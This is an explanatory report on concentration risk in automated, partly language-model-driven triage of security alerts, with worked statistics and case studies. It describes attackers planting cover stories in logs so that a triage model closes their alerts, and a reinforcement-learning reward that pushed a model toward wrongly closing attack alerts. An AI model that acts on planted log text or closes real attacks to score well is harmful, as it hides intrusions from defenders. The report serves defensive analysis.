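# Concentration risk in automated triage of security alerts

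## How security alerts are raised, sorted and closed by machine

Organisations log activity on their computers and networks, and they run software that searches those logs and raises an alert when it finds possible signs of intrusion. Most alerts have a harmless cause, and there are usually far more than staff can read, so many organisations now let software decide which alerts a person sees. That software may use a fixed rule, a statistical model that scores each alert or, increasingly, a language model that reads the alert, looks up its context and closes it if it seems harmless.

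Automated triage saves a great deal of work. It also means that one setting, such as the score below which the software closes an alert without involving anyone, can determine what happens to thousands of alerts. If that setting is wrong, it can hide every sign of an attack at once. This exposure is called concentration risk.

### From log record to closed alert

Analysts handle security alerts in a security operations centre (SOC), an in-house or contracted unit that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. Their main tool is a security information and event management system (SIEM), which gathers log records from laptops, servers, network equipment and cloud services and searches them as they arrive. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the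 usual division of labour, in which first-tier analysts sort incoming alerts, second-tier analysts investigate the serious ones, and a third tier does forensics and searches for intruders whom no alert has revealed.

When someone uses a program that comes with Windows to convert a file into plain text characters, their laptop logs the time, account, program and command. It sends this record to the SIEM, which compares it with every detection rule for that type of record. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, define a detection rule as a standing query, meaning a pattern over the fields of a log record that the system evaluates against each record in the stream. SigmaHQ, a public collection of such rules, has one for this event because intruders can encode files this way before smuggling them out. The record matches that rule, so an alert appears in the analysts' queue.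 According to the rule's notes, legitimate use will also trigger it.

The next step is triage, deciding whether to close the alert, leave it in the queue for a person or escalate it. An analyst would look up who owns the laptop, what else it did that hour, and whether the same rule fired last week and what came of it. If an administrator was preparing a file for a web server, the analyst would close the alert and pick a reason. Elastic's *Manage detection alerts* lists the reasons available in the company's SIEM, including "false positive" for normal activity, "benign positive" for real but acceptable activity, and "true positive" for an incident that the team has resolved. A closed alert leaves the queue but is not deleted. Analysts can reopen it, though they seldom have a reason to look at it.

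The team could also have written an exclusion for this administrator into the detection rule. The same event would then have raised no alert and left only a log record.

### How rare the real attacks are

Security teams rarely publish figures on their alerts. The most detailed count comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which covers network alerts from the security operations center of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Between April 2018 and July 2022, the center's monitoring software raised 115.6 million alerts, or between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 0.01% of them belonged to true attacks, meaning attacks that compromised a system or did damage.

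Most of the rest were not errors. At least 27% recorded real attacks that failed. Another 49% were known as benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what its author intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation. An alert about an outdated version of Java is a benign trigger if the organisation knows about the old version and has to keep it. Improving the rule alone will not remove such an alert, because deciding to ignore it requires knowledge about the organisation.

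The centre had nine security staff, who together could work 72 hours in an eight-hour day. At one minute per alert, reading all the alerts from the quietest day in the range would take 400 hours. From 2020 the centre let a router automatically block the addresses behind some alerts.

It is uncertain how far these rates apply to other organisations. The supercomputing centre runs a partly open network that researchers use from all over the world, which attracts a lot of probing. Yang and colleagues also saw only its network alerts, not those from software on individual machines. An ordinary company with a strict firewall may see fewer alerts and a different mix. But the skew itself is an old finding, which Ndichu and colleagues trace to Stefan Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson showed that even a very accurate classifier produces an unmanageable number of false alarms when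 real attacks are rare enough.

Suppose ten of a day's 100,000 alerts come from an attack. A triage model passes nine of those ten to the analysts, along with 1% of the harmless alerts, or about 1,000. The analysts now read about 1,009 alerts instead of 100,000, although fewer than one in a hundred of those comes from the attack. The model closes the tenth attack alert, so its miss rate (the share of attack alerts that triage wrongly closes) is 10%.

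The same arithmetic makes overall accuracy a poor guide to safety. On that day, a program that closed every alert would have been right 99.99% of the time. Vendors still quote agreement rates. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports that in customer trials a Stellar Cyber product closed 8,047 alerts by itself, 64% of all its verdicts, and agreed with human analysts 99.7% of the time. If that rate covers all of the roughly 12,600 verdicts, the software and the analysts disagreed on about 38. The agreement rate would be the same whether those were harmless alerts that the software escalated or attack alerts that it closed.

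### Alerts that nobody reads

Before automation, most security teams did not read every alert carefully. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* summarises a survey of 1,450 security professionals by the vendor Vectra AI, in which respondents put the average load in 2025 at 2,992 alerts a day and said that 63% of alerts go unaddressed. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because the figures are respondents' estimates and Vectra sells an AI product against alert fatigue. SentinelOne, also a vendor, similarly says that its AI investigates nearly three times as many alerts as analysts at the same customers reach by hand, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* (2026).

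The standard example of the harm from unread alerts is the breach of the American retailer Target, where security tools raised alerts in time but nobody acted on them. Ndichu and colleagues list several shortcuts that overloaded analysts take, including blanket suppression rules and reading only the alerts the tool has marked as severe.

Speed adds to the already strong case for automation. Elastic reports that its own security team cut an investigation from 30 minutes to under three by letting fixed queries close the obvious false positives and language-model agents investigate the rest. Alerts that a machine doesn't judge often go unread. But unread alerts stay open, so anyone who looks at the queue can see the backlog, whereas closed alerts leave the queue looking healthy.

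### Five kinds of shared decision

Automated triage depends on decisions that somebody makes once and the software then applies to many alerts. They take five forms.

- A score threshold. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, built a system in which several language-model agents triage alerts together. Its check on unusual cloud logins calls for action only if the login has a risk score above 1,000 and the account has been active recently. A login that scores 990 does not pass, whoever is behind it.
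- A suppression rule, meaning a standing instruction not to raise, show or keep open alerts that meet a condition. One SigmaHQ rule watches for the deletion of important scheduled tasks on Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus software kept setting it off, so a maintainer excluded every deletion by a machine account, as Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recount. While that exclusion stands, no machine account can trigger the rule, during an upgrade or at any other time.
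- A verdict on a group of similar alerts. Elastic's *Alert triage action steps* offers customers a way to close a batch of false positives and record a reason for it. A real attack alert in the batch goes with the others.
- A model version. Customers of Elastic's newest release choose the models for their triage agents from three tiers, Efficient, Balanced and Frontier. A team that moves down a tier to save money puts a different model in charge of every later alert.
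- A standing instruction or stored analyst feedback. Elastic's own security team attaches a written guide to each detection rule, and its agents follow that guide whenever the rule fires.

Feedback from past cases is easy to overlook because nobody sets it deliberately. Before the agents in Elastic's security team judge an alert, they receive the cases that analysts closed on the same rule over the past 30 days, along with the analysts' reasons. The agents are instructed to treat those reasons as the truth. Elastic reports that this and other added context raised the share of correct verdicts from 60% to 92% without a change of model, counting a verdict as correct if it matched the analyst's closure reason. The same feedback can also pass on analysts' errors. If an analyst mistakes an attack for routine activity, the agents will receive that judgement with every new alert from the same rule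 for the next 30 days. A person still closes each case in this set-up.

### Elastic's alert analysis workflow

Elastic added automated alert analysis to its SIEM in 2026, with version 9.5. A customer's installation can contain several "spaces", which are separate working areas for different departments, for example. Most settings apply to a whole space. The steps below follow the product's documentation, *Alert analysis workflow*.

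| Step | What the workflow does | What applies to every alert at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Runs when a detection rule with the workflow attached raises an alert | The list of attached rules, which staff can change in bulk |
| Context | Collects related alerts, details of the rule, how noisy it is and how similar alerts ended | Elastic's definition of what to collect, plus the record of past closures |
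| Verdict | Asks a language model to classify the alert as a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive, with a confidence score from 0 to 1 | One model and one agent, with its instructions, for the space |
| Record | Writes the verdict and its rationale into a note and tags the alert | The format of the tags |
| Closure | Closes false positives whose confidence falls within a set range | An on/off switch and the range, by default 0.85 to 1 |

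A SOC manager or SIEM engineer makes these choices on a single settings page. If the model gives a mistaken verdict on some type of attack with a confidence of 0.9, every alert of that type from an attached rule closes until the model stops making the mistake or someone changes the range.

Elastic's pages conflict on whether automatic closure is on by default. The documentation lists it as on, but *Journey to AlertZero*, the company's post about version 9.5, describes it as optional and off until the customer enables it. A team that relied on the post and attached the workflow to two hundred rules could start closing alerts that afternoon without intending to. *Alert Zero* (Elgut, 2026), an earlier version of the post, recommends starting with only notes and tags, then enabling closure one rule at a time.

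Elastic writes and maintains the workflow's definition, and customers cannot edit or delete it, according to Elastic's *Managed workflows*. A fault in the definition therefore affects many organisations. Elastic fixed a mild one in version 9.5.3, which had caused the workflow to write its notes into the default space instead of the space that held the alert.

Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026) reports that Elastic's newest release, version 9.6, announced in November 2026, includes a preview of agents that triage alerts and also tune detection rules. Depending on the agent, customers can choose among three levels of autonomy. In Manual mode, an analyst approves each action. In Assisted mode, the agents investigate rules and gaps in coverage on their own but need approval to make changes. In Supervised mode, the agents can take selected actions,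 and analysts review the results afterwards. Software that tunes rules can propose shared decisions as well as apply them.

### Concentration risk, wrongful closures and lost attacks

The term concentration risk comes from finance. If a bank lends mostly to one industry, a slump in that industry can make its loans fail together, even if the bank checked every borrower carefully. In alert triage, concentration risk is the risk of a large loss because the outcomes of many alerts depend on one shared decision, which may be a threshold, rule, model version, group verdict or instruction. The blast radius of a wrong shared decision is the set of alerts, systems and days it can affect.

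Human triage has some of this risk too. Analysts who all skip low-severity alerts will all miss the same attack. But analysts differ in their habits and in how tired they are, so many of their mistakes are unrelated. If an attack raises twenty alerts, there is a fair chance that an attentive analyst will see at least one. A model with a fixed setting treats similar alerts similarly, so twenty alerts may be only slightly more likely than one to expose the attack.

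A wrongful closure is the closure of one alert that a real attack raised. A lost attack is a detected attack whose alerts have all been closed. An incident that Yang and colleagues reconstructed shows that many alerts can be wrongfully closed without the attack being lost. In November 2021 an attacker entered a server at the supercomputing centre through a misconfigured database and used it to probe and attack machines elsewhere. The intrusion raised about 1,100 alerts, and 1,069 of them concerned one activity, repeated attempts to log in to websites.

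If the centre had automatically closed all alerts about such logins, it would have wrongly closed 97% of the alerts from this attack. But 32 others, for scanning, password guessing and invalid certificates, would have stayed open, so the attack would still have been visible in the queue. A rule that treated the server as a trusted research machine and closed every alert about it would have left only one alert open, for a scan from the attacker's own address. Scans are constant on open networks, and if the software had closed that alert too, nothing in the queue would have pointed to the break-in.

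Four of the 11 successful attacks on the centre during the period the alert data covers were undetectable from its network alerts, so sorting those alerts differently could not have caught them.

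## Why one shared decision produces rare but large losses

Suppose an attack raises 20 alerts, and the triage software has a 1% chance of wrongly closing each one. If it decides about each alert separately and its errors are independent, it wrongly closes 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 alerts on average. If it makes one decision and applies it to all 20, the average is still 0.2, but the errors are rarer and larger, because it wrongly closes all 20 alerts in 1% of cases and none in the other 99%.

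| | 20 independent decisions | One shared decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful closures | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one | 18% | 1% |
| Chance of all 20 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |
| Variance | 0.198 | 3.96 |

The variance is the average squared distance between the actual number of wrongful closures and the expected number. A single decision with error probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), here 0.0099. Twenty independent decisions have 20 times that variance. When one shared decision applies to all 20 alerts, each distance is 20 times as large as it would be for one alert, so the variance is 400 times as large, or 20 times that of the independent decisions.

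A shared decision goes wrong less often than independent decisions do. Independent decisions wrongly close at least one alert in almost one attack out of five, but nearly always only one or two, so the attack stays visible. Both approaches wrongly close the same number of alerts on average, but independent decisions lose practically no attacks, while the shared decision loses one in a hundred.

The same effect occurs when a manager makes one decision that applies to many alerts. A model that judges 100 attacks independently, with a 1% chance of error on each, misses one on average. If a manager instead sets one threshold for the year, with a 1% chance that it is wrong for this kind of attack, the average over 100 such attacks a year is also one. But the organisation misses all 100 attacks in about one year out of 100, and none in the other years.

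### Errors that are only partly shared

Most real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. The correlation r between the errors on two alerts is 0 if an error on one reveals nothing about the other, and 1 if they always go wrong together. For m alerts, the variance of the total is the sum of each alert's own variance, p(1 − p), and a term of r × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Together that makes:

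variance = m × p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The product of the first two factors is the variance for independent decisions, and correlation multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)r. This multiplier is 1 when r is 0 and m when r is 1. It is 2.9 for 20 alerts with a correlation of 0.1, and about 11 for 1,000 alerts with a correlation of only 0.01.

Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. It arises when they survey people in clusters, such as villages, whose members resemble one another. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives the example of a survey of 30 clusters of 30 with a design effect of 2, which corresponds to a correlation of just 0.03. Medical researchers who assign treatments to whole groups have to enlarge their samples by the same factor, as *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* explains. Likewise, if a triage system's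 errors within a type of alert have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 test alerts of that type give about as precise an estimate of the miss rate as ten independent ones.

The multiplier does not determine how likely a total loss is. For example, suppose 20 alerts have an error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.5. If one decision covers all 20 alerts in half of the attacks, and each alert gets its own decision in the other half, the chance of losing all 20 is 0.5%. If the error rate instead varies from attack to attack, following a beta distribution that makes most attacks easy to triage correctly and a few nearly impossible, the chance is about 0.05%, even though the variance is the same. An organisation that wants to know its chance of a total loss therefore needs to know how its errors arise.

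Language-model agents that investigate every alert individually can still make correlated mistakes, because a habit of reasoning can also act as a shared decision. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five triage designs built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a simulated attack. One design, ReAct, chooses each search based on the previous result. It closed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches for related activity found no records, and 30.3% of those for which at least one search found something.

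Alerts with no related records may be harder to judge, so the empty searches may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and newer models may treat missing records more carefully. Still, the pattern suggests how a single fault could cause many errors. If a log feed breaks, searches about every machine on that feed come back empty, and an agent that tends to close alerts after empty searches would close nearly all the attack alerts from those machines.

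### One verdict for a cluster of alerts

Some systems apply one verdict to many alerts by design. Carbon Filter (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) triages alerts from software that monitors individual computers. It takes the command line that started the program behind each alert and converts it into a short digest. Similar command lines produce similar digests, which the system groups into clusters. One month of customer data, about 102 million alerts, produced 16,299 clusters. Of these, 1,638 held 54.5% of the alerts, an average of about 34,000 each.

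Carbon Filter records what is normal for each cluster on 28 security features, such as the user name, the program's reputation and its digital signature. It matches a new alert to the nearest cluster and treats it as false only if all 28 features fit that cluster's baseline. This check matters because attackers often use legitimate programs and can imitate ordinary commands. But an attack that passes it once will pass again wherever its alerts look the same. Thousands of customers use the system, according to a later paper also titled *Carbon Filter* (Inam, Oliver and colleagues, 2025).

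Oliver and colleagues tested it on two sets of alerts that experts had labelled. In one set it removed 82.5% of the false alerts from the queue and none of the 108 malicious ones. In the other it removed 84% of the false alerts and 58 of 1,003 malicious ones, a miss rate of 5.7%. The researchers produced those 1,003 alerts by duplicating 88 originals to match real-world proportions. Copies of an alert get the same verdict, so the 58 misses may come from as few as about five distinct alerts, and the true miss rate could be well above or below 5.7%.

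The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure, 0.1% or less of malicious alerts misclassified. That figure fits the share of removed alerts that were malicious, because the 58 missed alerts are 0.08% of the 68,381 alerts the system removed but 5.7% of the malicious alerts. When attacks are rare, almost any system looks good on that measure, as it does on overall accuracy, so a buyer needs to ask what percentage of malicious alerts the system misses.

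### Counting effective decisions

An organisation can measure how concentrated its closures are with the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of each decision's share of all closures. One divided by the index is the effective number of decisions, which is the number of equally large decisions that would give the same index.

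Suppose one suppression rule makes 60% of closures and forty others make 1% each. The index is 0.6² + 40 × 0.01² = 0.364, so the effective number of rules is 1 / 0.364, or about 2.7. The organisation has 41 rules, but its closures are as concentrated as if it had fewer than three equally used ones. If every rule has the same probability p of being wrong and the rules err independently, the share of alerts that the organisation wrongly closes has a variance of p(1 − p) times the index. Splitting the large rule into six rules of 10% each would raise the effective number to almost 16, provided the six do not all contain the same mistake.

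The number of effective decisions depends on what counts as a decision. Carbon Filter's clusters amount to at most about 5,100 effective decisions, which is a wide spread, but they all rely on one list of 28 features and one method of finding outliers, so at that level there is a single decision. Similarly, a SOC that sends alerts from two hundred detection rules to one language model has a single decision at the model level. It makes sense to calculate the index separately for rules, thresholds and model versions, and to worry most about the level with the fewest effective decisions.

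The index also measures volume, which is a poor guide to whether a particular attack will stay visible. In the database intrusion that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, 97% of the alerts were of one type, which gives an effective number of 1.06 when alerts are grouped by type. Closing that type would still not have hidden the attack. Conversely, a rule that makes only 1% of an organisation's closures can hide an attack completely if all of the attack's alerts fall under it.

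### What an average miss rate can hide

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports results from a live system at Sophos, a company that monitors many customers' networks. AACT predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation, based largely on what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both at that customer and across all customers. It closes alerts that score below a threshold before an analyst sees them. Over six months, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and reduced the number shown to analysts by 61%, with a miss rate of 1.36%.

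To count the misses, Sophos held back a sample of the alerts that AACT was about to close and sent them to analysts. Each category of alert made up an equal share of the sample so that common categories would not crowd out rare ones. An alert counted as a miss if it should have gone into an investigation. Sophos also used the analysts' verdicts in later training, which excluded the alerts that AACT had closed.

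Even a low rate of 1.36% produces many errors over millions of alerts. In the six months of data behind the model, about 13% of alerts went into investigations. If the live alerts were similar, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 of them. Turcotte and colleagues put the figure at under one a week for each customer. They found that in all but two cases, the same security event raised other alerts that AACT did pass on. Both exceptions stemmed from alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

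This is good evidence that most wrongful closures do not lose an attack. But the two lost events are a minimum, because when the software closes every alert from an event, the event is discovered only if the sample includes one of those alerts or somebody notices the attack by other means.

The overall miss rate also doesn't show how misses are distributed across types of alert. Suppose a system wrongly closes 136 of 10,000 attack alerts, which consist of 100 alerts of each of 100 types. It may have closed one or two of every type, in which case an attack that raises several alerts will almost certainly have some left open. Or it may have closed all 100 alerts of one type and 36 of another. The miss rate is 1.36% in both cases, but in the second case, an attacker whose methods raise only the type of alert that is always closed would get past the system every time.

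A sample that draws equally from each category can reveal such a blind spot if it is large enough and someone examines the results for each category separately. If one in 1,000 closures in a category is wrong, analysts must review about 3,000 closures from that category for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong one.

Test results show that misses are uneven across types of incident. All five designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared missed the same 26 attack alerts. Twenty of these came from scans for weaknesses in the website software WordPress, although such scans accounted for only 94 of the 225 attack alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, reports an average detection rate of 97.1% for its agent. The rate was 99.3% for password guessing, 97.3% for unauthorised access and 94.0% for misconfigurations, so the agent was more than eight times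 as likely to miss a misconfiguration as a password-guessing attack. Neither test found a type that went completely undetected, but both used categories too broad to reveal a narrow blind spot.

### Days until discovery

The size of the loss also depends on how long a wrong decision stays in force. If it closes every alert it covers, then:

expected misses = alerts closed per day × share that are attacks × days until discovery

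Suppose a faulty rule closes 2,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them come from attacks, the share that Yang and colleagues measured across all alerts at their supercomputing centre. If the team discovers the fault after 30 days, the expected number of attack alerts closed is 2,000 × 0.0001 × 30 = 6. If it takes 7 days, the expected number is 1.4. Earlier discovery cuts the expected loss by more than three quarters, even though the rule is just as likely to be wrong.

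Six is an average, and the actual number will usually be zero or much larger because attack alerts arrive in bursts. If each attack raises 20 alerts and all of them fall under the rule, an average of six alerts means an average of 0.3 attacks. Assuming attacks arrive at random, the chance of missing at least one attack is 26% over 30 days and 7% over seven days.

The share of attacks is the most uncertain of the three factors. Teams write suppression rules for alerts that have proved harmless, so the share under a given rule may be far below 0.01%. It can rise sharply if an attacker learns which alerts the rule suppresses. The number of days is easier to control. An exclusion changes the detection rule permanently, as Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out, so the number of days keeps growing unless somebody reviews the exclusion.

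### The case for centralised decisions

Twenty separate decisions are not necessarily better than one, because the people making them also make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates the effect of having analysts who judge 90% of real attacks correctly review more of an automated system's alerts. The combined system detects 97.1% of attacks when there are enough analysts to review 12% of the alerts, but 88.5% when there are enough to review them all, because the analysts can then dismiss any real attack that the software found. Reviewing every alert also reduces the probability that a false alarm leads to action from 12.6% to 0.7%.

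That calculation assumes each attack has only one chance of being discovered. When an attack raises several alerts, the comparison depends as much on whether errors are correlated as on accuracy. *SIR-Bench* compares its agent's 97.1% with a typical 85% to 90% for second-tier analysts under time pressure, a range that comes from operational data rather than a head-to-head test. If an attack raises three alerts, analysts who independently miss 15% of attack alerts would miss all three 0.3% of the time. An agent that misses 2.9% of attack alerts but gives all three the same verdict would miss the attack 2.9% of the time, almost nine times as often as the analysts, even though it misses about a fifth as many individual alerts.

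But that assumes the analysts read all three alerts. If they read only 37% of alerts, as Vectra AI's survey implies, their chance of missing all three rises to 32%. For a team that cannot keep up with its queue, an agent with perfectly correlated errors would still be a large improvement.

The consistency that makes a wrong shared decision so damaging also makes it easier to find by testing. A seeded attack is a harmless imitation, run to check that its alert reaches a person. If a rule closes every alert of some type, one seeded attack of that type will expose the fault, provided someone thinks to test that type. If analysts instead miss 1% of such alerts at random, it takes about 300 seeded attacks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, and the result won't point to a particular cause.

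A shared decision is also easier to correct. When customers or experts find a malicious alert in one of Carbon Filter's clusters, Oliver and colleagues mark the cluster as contaminated and send its later alerts to a separate scoring model instead of judging them against the cluster's baseline. One correction covers a cluster that may receive tens of thousands of alerts a month, whereas retraining a team of analysts takes time and has uneven results. The correction applies only to future alerts, so any attack alerts the cluster has already hidden stay out of the queue until somebody retrieves them.

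## Tuning errors in thresholds, training and model updates

When a team shortens its queue by moving a threshold, retraining a model or switching to a newer one, it can unintentionally close alerts about real attacks along with the false alarms. The queue looks better whether or not this happens.

### How the cost of a miss sets the threshold

Closing an alert unread makes sense only if it costs less on average than reviewing it:

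probability of attack × cost of a miss < cost of a review

If a review costs $20 and a miss costs $1 million, the software should close an alert only when the probability of attack is below 0.002%, or one in 50,000. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, about 0.01% of alerts came from true attacks, so even an average alert there would be worth reviewing at these costs. Before closing an alert, the software would need evidence that it was less than a fifth as likely as average to come from an attack.

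The cost of a miss here is the average cost of one wrongful closure, which is usually lower than the cost of a successful attack because other alerts may still expose the attacker. If only one wrongful closure in 100 lets a $1 million attack succeed, the average cost is $10,000 and the threshold rises to 0.2%. This reduction does not apply if the same setting would also close the attack's other alerts.

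Few teams could afford to follow the rule strictly. Reviewing the 24,000 alerts from the centre's quietest day at $20 each would cost $480,000. A team with a fixed budget has to close some alerts that a person should review under the rule, but it can at least work out how much risk it is accepting.

Many thresholds are round numbers that were not calculated this way. By default, Elastic's workflow closes an alert if the model is at least 0.85 confident that it is a false positive. If that confidence is read as a probability, the workflow can close an alert that has a 15% chance of being an attack, 7,500 times the limit in the example.

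Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated the effect of such a choice with two simple models on a public dataset of network traffic. Raising the score needed for escalation from 0.5 to 0.7 increased missed attacks from 23,693 to 32,490 with one model and from 27,400 to 27,509 with the other. They then corrected the scores to match observed frequencies and treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at about 9%. Misses fell to 2,286 and 77 respectively, while false alarms rose by 50% or more. The traffic contains far more attacks than a real network does, so these totals are a poor guide to real ones. But the same increase in the threshold affected the two models very differently, so a team that replaces its model has to set the threshold again.

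### Why a stated confidence is not a probability of attack

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. When a calibrated model gives alerts a 1% chance of being attacks, about 1% of them are. Language models usually state their confidence as part of their answer, and those numbers are often poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. An attack that closely resembles routine administration is a hard case, so models may be most overconfident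 where wrongly closing an alert does the most harm.

Training is part of the reason models overstate their confidence. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), training models to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer pushes their stated confidence towards certainty. The paper also found well-calibrated information about accuracy in the models' internal activity, but this was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Small models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct.

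Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still help rank alerts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's stated chances of resolving 87 open mathematical conjectures with its results. The stated chances were much too high, but when a conjecture the model resolved was paired with one it did not, the resolved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. Scores like these could help decide which alerts an analyst reads first, but a threshold for closing alerts requires the scores themselves to be accurate.

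Checking a probability as small as 0.002% is also impractical. To be 95% sure that fewer than one in 50,000 closed alerts came from an attack, analysts would have to review about 150,000 closures and find no attacks. At $20 per review, that would cost $3 million.

Classifiers trained on labelled attacks calculate a probability directly, but it can be badly wrong for a type of attack missing from their training. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested models that screen web requests and pass suspicious ones to a slower reviewer, leaving one type of attack out of training at a time. One type they left out was path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside a website's public folders. A detector built on the small language model ModernBERT gave 37% to 60% of these attacks a probability below 5%. Even with a threshold loose enough to escalate 5%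 of harmless requests, it escalated only 50% to 81% of these attacks. It escalated nearly all of them when its training included path traversal.

Those ranges cover ten training runs, so retraining alone can change how many attacks of a new type a detector misses. Two commercial models used without further training, Jev and Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of attacks of every type, with the same false-alarm rate on harmless requests as the trained detectors. However, their training data is undisclosed and may have included these public attacks.

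### Triage in a simulated company

Lost attacks are hard to count in a real company because nobody knows about all of them. For *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) therefore simulated a company based on Google's published descriptions of its own infrastructure. The simulated company has 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 log sources, which produce about 415,000 records a day. The simulation includes 26 types of attack and legitimate activity that resembles them.

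Software first combined suspicious signs into alerts. A language model then read each alert along with up to 25 of the log records behind it and some background, such as an employee's role and usual hours. The system closed the alert if the model judged it benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. In the main test, a two-day run, 39 of 73 attacks raised alerts. For 59 of the 114 alerts that counted towards the results, the records given to the model included at least one from an attack.

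| | Before triage | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Attack alerts closed | – | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks lost | – | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives. Flash-lite left the shorter queue but missed five more attacks, so a team that judged the models by queue length would have chosen the worse one. Wrongly closing an alert was also much more likely to lead to a missed attack in the simulation than at Sophos, where the event behind a wrongly closed alert had almost always raised another alert that analysts saw. The attacks detected in the simulation had raised fewer than two alerts each on average.

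The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their errors. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always states 50% scores 0.25. The two models scored 0.25 and 0.18. Repeating the triage run did not help either, because it gave the same verdict as before on each of the 169 alerts that the model had read, including those from the warm-up period.

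When Canale removed the background details about employees and services, the share of all attacks still visible after flash-lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false positives. A broken link to the staff directory could therefore hide almost a third of the attacks that would otherwise still be visible, without changing the number of false alarms in the queue. Letting flash-lite search the logs itself raised the share to 47%, but false positives rose to 18.7 a day.

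These percentages probably do not carry over to a real company. The simulation had about 49 attacks a day, and more than half the alerts came from attacks. Its logs were also unusually complete, which should make triage easier. The sample was small too. Gemini 4 lost 31% of 39 attacks, but even if the attacks were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 19% to 46%.

Canale also found that attackers could get more alerts closed by planting cover stories in the logs, and that fixed limits on what the model may close kept alerts for many attacks open.

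The detection rules also did worse on new types of attack. Canale tuned them when the simulation had 16 types of attack, partly by silencing rules for users and machines whose harmless activity kept triggering them. The tuned rules detected 85% of attacks of those types, but only 22% of attacks of ten types Canale added later.

### A reward that favoured closing

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to triage alerts. The first stage was supervised training, in which the model learned from alerts with correct answers attached. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model gave several answers to each alert and training reinforced those that earned the highest reward. Apart from smaller adjustments for citing the right evidence, the rewards were:

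| | Close | Send for review | Call malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless alert | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Attack alert | −1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Under this reward scheme, the policy that earns the most is to close every alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack, even though closing an attack earns the lowest reward. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it for review earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more than review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4. Calling the alert malicious earns 1.5p − 0.5, which is also less than closing earns at any such p.

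That limit is 20,000 times the 0.002% in the earlier example. Under the reward, closing an attack is only 1.5 times as bad as reviewing a harmless alert, because closing an attack scores 1.5 points less than reviewing it, and reviewing a harmless alert scores 1 point less than closing it. In the dollar example, a miss costs 50,000 times as much as a review.

Canale left ten attack types out of the model's training to test how it would handle unfamiliar attacks. Four of the ten raised a total of 83 alerts that reached triage.

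| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unseen-type attack alerts closed | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |

Every run of reinforcement learning increased wrongful closures of both familiar and unseen types of alert, while a second pass of supervised training reduced them. The result for unseen types depends heavily on one type, the use of emergency access without an emergency, which accounts for 56 of the 83 alerts.

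In a single run where Canale instead trained the model on all the attack types, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. A team that trained and tested on the same attack types could have seen a similar improvement and deployed the model.

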